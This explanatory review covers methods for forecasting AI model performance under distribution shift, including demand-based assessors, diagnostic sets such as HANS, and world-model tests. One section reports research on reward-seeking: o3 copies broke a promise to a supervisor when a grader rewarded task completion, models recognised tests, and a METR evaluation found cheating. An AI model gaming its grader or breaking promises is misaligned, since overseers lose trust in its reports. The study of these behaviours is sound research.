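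*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that training methods that did well on some benchmarks designed to test for shortcuts did poorly on others. It proposes that two benchmarks should rank the methods similarly if shortcuts cause similar difficulty on both, and concludes that some common benchmarks are not valid tests. Its measure of that difficulty depends on the model, so a benchmark that is a fair test for one model could be too easy for another.

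### What the failures imply about needing the process

Outcomes alone revealed most of these failures. OODSelect uses only a table of right and wrong answers and each model's source accuracy. This supports the view that a forecaster who samples widely enough doesn't need to know how a model works. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples. Anyone with the results for individual examples can separate the kinds again.

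But finding the hidden group of X-rays took 1,800 models and 71,433 labelled images. Testing a good guess about the process can take much less work. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. The model's training images often showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A radiologist who suspected that the model was relying on the tube could test the model on a few hundred X-rays of collapsed lungs with no tube.

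The radiologist only needs to suspect that the missing tube matters, since the outcomes will show whether it does. But this is a suspicion about the solution process, and without it nobody would have a reason to collect images without the tube. Deciding that a benchmark is misspecified takes the same kind of judgement, because someone has to say which cues the models might be using and which of those don't belong to the task.

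People can't always guess the cue a model uses. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that humans have not yet been able to see. Here, a broad search through outcomes might find a group of failures that no radiologist would have thought to test for.

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate, which would be a reason to leave some shortcuts alone. If chest tubes accompanied collapsed lungs equally often in every hospital, a model that relied on them would keep its average accuracy, and a forecaster could predict that average from a misspecified benchmark. But the model would still miss the undiagnosed patients it is meant to find.

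Reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts can also make it less accurate on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images where familiar shortcuts give the wrong answer. As the training set covered more kinds of shortcut, both models did better on images with shortcuts of kinds they hadn't seen, but worse on ordinary images. Someone choosing between the versions would need to estimate how often misleading images will appear in use.

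## Forecasting success on single tasks from their demands

Accuracy on a group of inputs is more informative than an overall average, but many users want to know whether a model will get one particular question right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Someone who has only that figure must forecast a 79.8% chance of success for every question, from the easiest to the hardest.

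Human intuition doesn't predict very well which tasks a model will complete. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle with a game such as Pokémon. Zhou and colleagues also cite a challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates whether a model will succeed on a given item. To build one, researchers run the model on many items, mark its answers, describe each item by its features, and train a classifier to predict the marks from the features. The assessor can then forecast the result on a new item before the model attempts it.

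How well an assessor predicts success depends heavily on the features it uses, as Adder B shows. Suppose half of Adder B's sums have two digits and half have twenty, and it gets 95.5% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones right. An assessor that uses only the length of each sum has an AUROC of 0.82, meaning that it ranks a random success above a random failure 82% of the time (counting ties as half). If all the sums have twenty digits, the same assessor does no better than chance and scores 0.5. An assessor that checks for a column summing to nine just left of a column summing to ten or more scores 1 in both cases.

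Many earlier assessors used features that a neural network extracted from the text of the question. Some worked well on familiar kinds of question. One, a small language model, screened out nearly half of a larger model's failures in advance. But such features are hard to interpret, and Zhou and colleagues say these assessors usually extrapolate poorly to new kinds of task.

### Rating what a question demands

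Zhou and colleagues' own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), describes what answering each question requires, using 18 scales they wrote. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two measure how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks (atypicality) and how long a competent person would need to answer it (volume).

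A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. For a multiple-choice question with four options it is 75%.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or more". A written rubric describes every level and gives three example questions. In one test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

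The levels are roughly logarithmic. At level 3, about three people in 1,000 can answer, so a sample of 1,000 should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can. At level 4, the proportion falls to about three in 10,000. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls the original conversion between levels and human success rates a rule of thumb. It recalibrates the levels using people's test results, adjusted with the help of a language model to represent the world's population.

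Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. It still made some clear mistakes, such as giving a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science when the people gave it a 0.

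### Building an ability profile

The researchers applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Someone with a new model can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on these questions and mark its answers.
2. For each level of each scale, select the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the share the model got right.
3. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to these shares. This is the model's characteristic curve for that demand.
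4. Read off the demand level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the model's ability on that scale.
5. Train a random forest to predict the marks from all 19 features. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits the questions by rules such as "logical reasoning above 3".

The first four steps produce a profile of 18 abilities, and the fifth produces the assessor. Each model has its own profile and assessor, which don't depend on any other model's results.

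The open model Llama-3.1-405B had a natural science ability of 4.3, so it should succeed about half the time on questions with a demand level of 4.3, more often at level 3 and less often at level 5. It averaged 62% on the relevant questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

That property is useful for forecasting under distribution shift, but it holds only if questions at each level stay the same in other respects. Step 2 allows other demands to be as high as the one of interest. If most level-4 science questions in the collection also require level-4 mathematics, the science curve partly measures mathematics. A new set of science questions without the mathematics could give a different curve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in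 their collection.

The ratings can help explain why a model does much worse on one test than on another. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. More of the hard problems require level-4 reasoning, which is close to this model's ability, where its chance of success falls fastest as demands rise. A much weaker or much stronger model would lose fewer points. Because these scores were already known, explaining them is weaker evidence of how well the method forecasts unknown ones.

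### One question and one profile

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a forecast using only four abilities. The last row of the table applies a formula from their supplement, 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's demand.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
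| Chance of meeting the demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is too low. That is reasonable if the lowest chance decides the outcome, which would make the forecast 12%. But the supplement combines the chances using a generalised mean,

S = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)/n]^(1/r),

where the x's are the chances and r sets how much the low ones count. An ordinary average (r = 1) gives 67%. The value that ranked successes and failures best in their tests, r = 0.25, gives 57%, so this formula narrowly forecasts a success.

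With more scales, one weakness lowers the result even less. The full formula has 19 terms, including one for guessing. If 18 of them were 95% and the other was 12%, even the geometric mean, which gives low values more weight than r = 0.25 does, would be 85%.

How to combine the chances depends on whether one ability can make up for another. Someone who can't see a friend's face clearly may recognise the voice instead, but good arithmetic won't help a person who doesn't know which medical equation to use. The random forest doesn't require this to be specified in advance, because it learns from the model's results which combinations of demands lead to failure. Its AUROC averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.76 for the formula.

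### Three tests of the forecasts

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their accuracy on the questions ranged from 10% for the old model Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1. All are now well behind the best models.

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two that used only the text of each question. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The other was a random forest whose features were averages of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They tested all three on new questions from tasks in the training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it.

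They also measured calibration, how closely the forecast chances of success match the actual success rates. If an assessor gives each of 1,000 questions a 70% chance and the model gets 660 right, the gap is 0.04. The calibration error averages such gaps across different forecast probabilities.

| Test | Measure | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
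| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

These are averages across the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. They come from the preprint of March 2025. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026, and Zhou and colleagues give almost identical AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 in its supplement. (Two captions there attach the last two figures to the opposite tests, apparently by mistake.)

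On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor distinguished successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama, though it was better calibrated. It trained in four seconds per model on a laptop chip, while the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor's advantage in AUROC appeared only as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, it still ranked about a quarter of success–failure pairs in the wrong order.

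The word embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. The design of the test may be partly responsible. When researchers leave out an easy benchmark, the remaining questions are harder on average, so an assessor that has learned little except the average success rate will predict too low a rate for the easy benchmark and, for the same reason, too high a rate for a hard one. If the forecasts for all benchmarks go into a single ranking, these errors can push the AUROC below 0.5.

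If tasks from all the benchmarks were ranked together, telling easy benchmarks from hard ones would also raise an assessor's AUROC, much as sum length did for Adder B. So an AUROC of 0.75 across many benchmarks doesn't show that the assessor would do as well within one of them.

Publicity for the method has overstated these results. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on new questions from familiar tasks and is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a way to predict performance on any task, but the test questions were all text, and few resembled the work of AI agents.

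### Why the forecasts got worse on new benchmarks

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, were much harder to forecast on new benchmarks than on new questions from familiar tasks. The difference was smaller for other models. The table gives the demand-based assessor's AUROC in both settings, then the fine-tuned Llama's AUROC on new benchmarks.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy | Demands, new questions | Demands, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks |
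|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model | Yes | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For o1, the demand ratings had almost no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama in AUROC, but they were still much better calibrated (an error of 0.02 against 0.10).

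Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. The first is that 20 benchmarks don't cover all the combinations of demands. Some benchmarks, such as a set of chemistry tasks, have demands unlike the others', so when one is left out, the assessor has to predict results for combinations that were rare in its training data. The second is that the collection contains too few very hard questions. The strongest models often succeed even at level 5, so an assessor has few failures to learn from. The researchers hypothesize that a more varied collection could make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones.

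Both explanations are plausible, but they don't fully account for the table. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model attempted the same questions and got nearly the same share right, so each provided a similar number of failures to learn from. Yet the AUROC fell by 0.06 for one and 0.14 for the other.

Randomness doesn't explain it well either. Reasoning models usually generate text with more randomness, so they may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. That should make them harder to forecast on familiar tasks too, but the gap there was only about 0.05.

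The link between rated demands and success seems to vary more across benchmarks for reasoning models than for other models. This could be because reasoning models solve different kinds of task in different ways, or because their training favoured certain kinds. An assessor that sees only demands and marks can't tell these possibilities apart. Good forecasts for one model are therefore not enough reason to trust the method with another of similar accuracy.

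### How much the detailed ratings add

Zhou and colleagues tested a much simpler assessor, a random forest trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. It did surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. The detailed ratings were much better for predicting GPT-4o's own success on new benchmarks (0.83 against 0.73), but the single rating was slightly better for two of DeepSeek's reasoning models.

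The researchers also tried leaving out some of the features:

| Features | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Six features predicted success nearly as well as nineteen, but it isn't clear that the same six would work for other models and benchmarks. The most informative features differed between model families.

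Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, predicted success poorly, with an AUROC of only about 0.6 on new tasks and benchmarks. This suggests that the content of the scales matters, not just having a language model rate the questions.

GPT-4o was both the annotator and the most predictable model, so it might have rated questions as demanding when it would itself get them wrong. To check, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with another model, DeepSeek-V3. The average AUROC on new benchmarks was almost the same, at 0.74, and GPT-4o remained the most predictable model on familiar tasks. This makes such a bias less likely, though both annotators are language models and may rate difficulty in similar ways.

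*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small, varied sample of questions from which to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark. With 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, the estimates were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points. That would be almost a third of the score for a model that scores 10%. Estimating a benchmark score this way is easier than forecasting success on single questions from an unseen benchmark, because the sample comes from the benchmark itself.

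People want to forecast models' propensities, meaning their tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as their abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures both. Zhou and colleagues had suggested scales for propensities as a possible extension, with safety and fairness in mind.

### Whether a list of demands describes a process

The demand-based assessor is evidence against the strongest claim, that predicting a model's performance under distribution shift always requires knowing its solution process. The assessor learns from the model's right and wrong answers, without examining the model's internals or written steps, and its forecasts for new benchmarks are well above chance.

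However, it relies on a theory of what tasks require as well as on outcomes. Its features come from this theory, which the researchers adapted from work on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. In this respect the approach resembles Embretson's construct representation. The text-based assessors learned from the same answers without such a theory, and they did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

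One could call a demand profile a thin description of process, since a rating such as level-4 logical reasoning describes some of the work needed to answer a question. The three features that don't measure ability or knowledge (atypicality, unguessability and volume) are even more suggestive of process. They indicate how likely a model is to answer a familiar question from memory, guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, or fail a long question through many small mistakes. Together, these three features gave an AUROC of 0.74 on new questions.

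Demand ratings describe the question rather than the model. A question can require reasoning from a person but only recall from a model that has memorised the answer. The atypicality rating hints at when that might happen, but no rating shows whether it did. Two models that get the same questions right will have the same ability profile, even if one reasons and the other recalls memorised answers.

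The ratings are also too coarse to pick out some failures. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar wordings of a question will usually get the same ratings, even when a model answers only one correctly. The sums 48 + 27 and 95 + 7 would almost certainly get the same ratings too, since both are short and ordinary. An assessor for Adder B would then give them the same chance of success, although B always gets the first right and the second wrong.

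A researcher could fix this by adding a feature for columns that sum to nine next to a carry. The assessor could then learn to forecast B perfectly, and would still need only B's marked answers to do so. But the researcher would first have to suspect that such columns matter, either from a pattern in B's mistakes or from an idea of how B adds.

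## Inferring the process from answers to chosen inputs

Someone who suspects that columns of nines cause trouble for an adding machine can choose sums that would reveal it. The general procedure has four steps:

1. List the processes that could have produced the model's existing answers.
2. Find inputs on which those processes would give different answers. These form a diagnostic set.
3. Run the model on them and discard every process that doesn't fit the results.
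4. Forecast performance on other new inputs from the process that is left.

Suppose a machine might work like Adder A, like Adder B, or like a third adder, C, which looks two columns to the right for a carry instead of one. A single sum, 995 + 7, separates all three:

| Candidate | 48 + 27 | 95 + 7 | 995 + 7 | Accuracy on random twenty-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 102 | 1002 | 100% |
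| B | 75 | 002 | 0902 | 40% |
| C | 75 | 102 | 0002 | 92% |

If the machine answers 0902, the forecaster can predict 40% for twenty-digit sums without running any.

The procedure can rule out only the processes that someone has listed. A machine that looks three columns to the right also answers 1002, so a forecaster who hadn't thought of it would mistake it for A. However long a run of nines the tester tries, some other machine could get that run right and fail on a longer one.

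### Shortcuts in a reading task

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this procedure on models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected three shortcuts, each of which makes a model answer "yes" too readily:

| Shortcut | Answer "yes" if the second sentence | Example where "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
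| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

There was good reason to suspect these shortcuts, because 2,158 examples in MNLI, the standard training set, supported the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. A model could get about half of those 261 right without abandoning the shortcut by adding another crude rule, which is to answer "contradiction" when only the first sentence contains "not".

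Their diagnostic set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so a model couldn't get a pair right by noticing that the second sentence was implausible.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, which was then one of the best. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed. A model that was merely guessing should get about half of each kind right, so these low scores are more informative about how the models reached their answers than scores near 50% would have been.

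Even so, none of the three rules fully describes BERT. The overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer both when the second sentence swaps the subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer") and when the first sentence joins two people with "and". BERT got 0% of the first kind of pair right, but 39% of the second.

### A hundred training runs with the same score

That result came from one copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same MNLI examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. The table shows their accuracy on the ordinary test and on HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails.

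| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All HANS pairs where overlap fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| People joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
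| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the ordinary test, pairs of runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. Those answers alone would not have been enough to tell which runs would do well on swapped sentences. The other runs' results on HANS wouldn't have helped much either, since accuracy on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. But twenty swapped sentences would be enough to distinguish a run that gets none right from one that gets two thirds right.

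After testing a few runs on passives, however, a forecaster could safely have predicted that the next run would get nearly all of them wrong, without testing that run or knowing how it worked.

There is some evidence that the runs' different answers reflect differences inside the networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 runs. They grouped the runs by whether one could gradually change one network's weights into another's without passing through much worse networks. The resulting groups were essentially the same as the better and worse performers on the overlap pairs.

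### Taxi routes with detours

Researchers have also used chosen inputs to test whether a model has a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings are arranged and change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks through the streets.

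Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid for new pairs of starting points and destinations. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

A driver with a correct map can recover from a wrong turn, but a model that has only learned common sequences of turns might not. To test this, the researchers added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

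| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes averaged nearly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour nearly always made a route invalid.

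Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

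Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk model and concluded instead that it had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually gave the correct turn for the new position.

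This happened because the model's representations of different intersections overlap. Its record of the taxi's position became much weaker when the taxi was late in its journey but still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of one of the tests, and repeated detours create more of them. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the record of the correct position throughout the detour test, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. The weak record therefore explains some of the model's failures, though many remained after this correction.

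Vafa and colleagues correctly warned that detours would cause failures. But the failures couldn't show whether the model had a bad map or a good map with unreliable tracking of its position, because either would cause them. The original interpretation, that the map was bad, holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes. In that model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy, and it never succeeded in their detour test.

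### Orbits and the law of gravity

Changing the task can also distinguish two processes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The transformer predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The model could have predicted the planets' positions by using Newton's law of gravitation or by recognising the shapes of orbits, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

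They then fine-tuned the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of them left out distance. When the program was run on predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

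This is good evidence that the original model doesn't readily apply Newton's law to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the model predicts orbits, because a network may contain information that a little extra training doesn't reveal. The strange formulas also don't show that the model computes them, since the search program returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

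The ordinary test predicted the model's accuracy on new solar systems very well but gave no warning about forces.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the whole board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The model seemed to have kept enough information to choose legal moves, but not to answer every other question about the board.

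They also measured whether models treated sequences of moves alike when the sequences led to the same board, and differently when they led to different boards. Models that did better on this measure also tended to do better on new tasks, such as identifying which player had more pieces. The comparison covered only five types of network, but it suggests diagnostic results can help predict performance on tasks outside the diagnostic set.

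### Asking a model for its rule

A tester can also ask a language model for the rule behind its answer and check both. In 2025, Claas Beger and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3 and other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. When the models received the grids as text, they often gave correct answers but rules based on superficial features, and they did this more often than people did. When they received images, their answers were much less accurate, but many of their rules were still correct.

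Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of the rules in one format and underestimate it in the other. OpenAI and its competitors have since released several generations of models, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to the gaps in current models.

A model's stated rule is not always the rule it used. Stated rules are still useful for suggesting candidates, which the tester can then check on inputs where those candidates predict different answers.

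### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way might learn to do what users want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. If the grader rewards what users want, both processes produce the same behaviour, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart.

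A tester could write a prompt in which the grader rewards something different from what the user wants. But capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

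gap = (share of answers in the style when the grader wants it) − (share when the users want it).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because in earlier trials, which described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers think they trained this version less thoroughly and that the original model already favoured the grader. The trained version still leaned more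 towards users than the original did, so the method may be more reliable for comparing models than for classifying a single one.

They then applied it to copies of o3 saved at four stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

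Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
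|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested the late copy only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would predict a 9% rate of broken promises. If that belief changed, the prediction could be wrong by 78 percentage points.

These copies of o3 are older than today's models and lack the safety training of released ones, so their exact rates don't carry over. But newer models still aim at the grader in some tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup.

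### Comparing processes without a list of candidates

Sometimes a forecaster only needs to know whether two models work differently. For example, a company might use one model to check another's answers, but the check won't help much if both make the same mistakes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated such differences from ordinary text. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models' answers shared. The program can compress two texts together into a much smaller file if they share many patterns. The researchers adjusted the measure for how often each character occurred, so that it mainly reflected the order of the characters.

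Models that differed more on this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

That is too weak to predict much about a particular pair, though it could help someone choose among many. Tieman and Markou also caution that a limited set of outputs can't identify a unique mechanism.

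### What an agent's success reveals about its model of the world

A theorem can show that an agent's behaviour contains certain information even when nobody has a list of candidate processes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned what causes what in its environment. They measure success by regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets on average than the best possible policy would.

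The theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which affects its reward but not its environment. The best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The shifts change individual variables by rules that don't depend on the other variables, such as setting every patient's temperature to 39 degrees. They also include random mixtures of these changes. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must have low regret under all of them.

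Under these assumptions, a researcher who knows the rewards can recover the environment's causal structure and probabilities by watching how the agent's decisions change. This works for almost all environments; the exceptions have finely balanced probabilities. If the agent's regret is always zero, the recovered causal model is exact. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to it, and some weak causal links may be missing.

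The researcher gets this information by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program must diagnose flu or a cold without seeing any symptoms, and scores one point for each correct diagnosis. An unknown share p of patients have flu. The researcher gives a randomly chosen share w of patients a cold instead of whatever they had, so the share with flu becomes (1 − w)p. The best possible program switches its diagnosis from flu to a cold when this share falls to one half. If it switches at w = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

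A program with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch a little too early or too late, so p could be from 0.784 to 0.816. To test whether fever causes flu, the researcher could raise every patient's temperature and repeat the experiment. If p is still 0.8, fever doesn't cause flu.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act repeatedly, affect their environment and pursue many goals. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another stays fixed.

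A goal can require up to n steps in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer alternatives. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The researcher can then estimate each P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

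| True probability P | Steps n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 10% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 10% | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 90% | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 10% | 0.005 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In the last row, however, the possible error is almost five times the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard with a very poor model of rare events, which may be the ones a safety forecaster cares about.

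To estimate the chance that pushing a door opens it, the researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 pushes. The door must open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The researcher raises r from zero until the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r". If it switches at about r = 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

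In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of this procedure worked even with agents that failed some goals completely. Its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents, which pursue only what happens immediately after their next action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. An agent that always picks the left-hand door may do so because that door leads outside 90% of the time and the right-hand door does 80% of the time, or because the figures are 20% and 10%.

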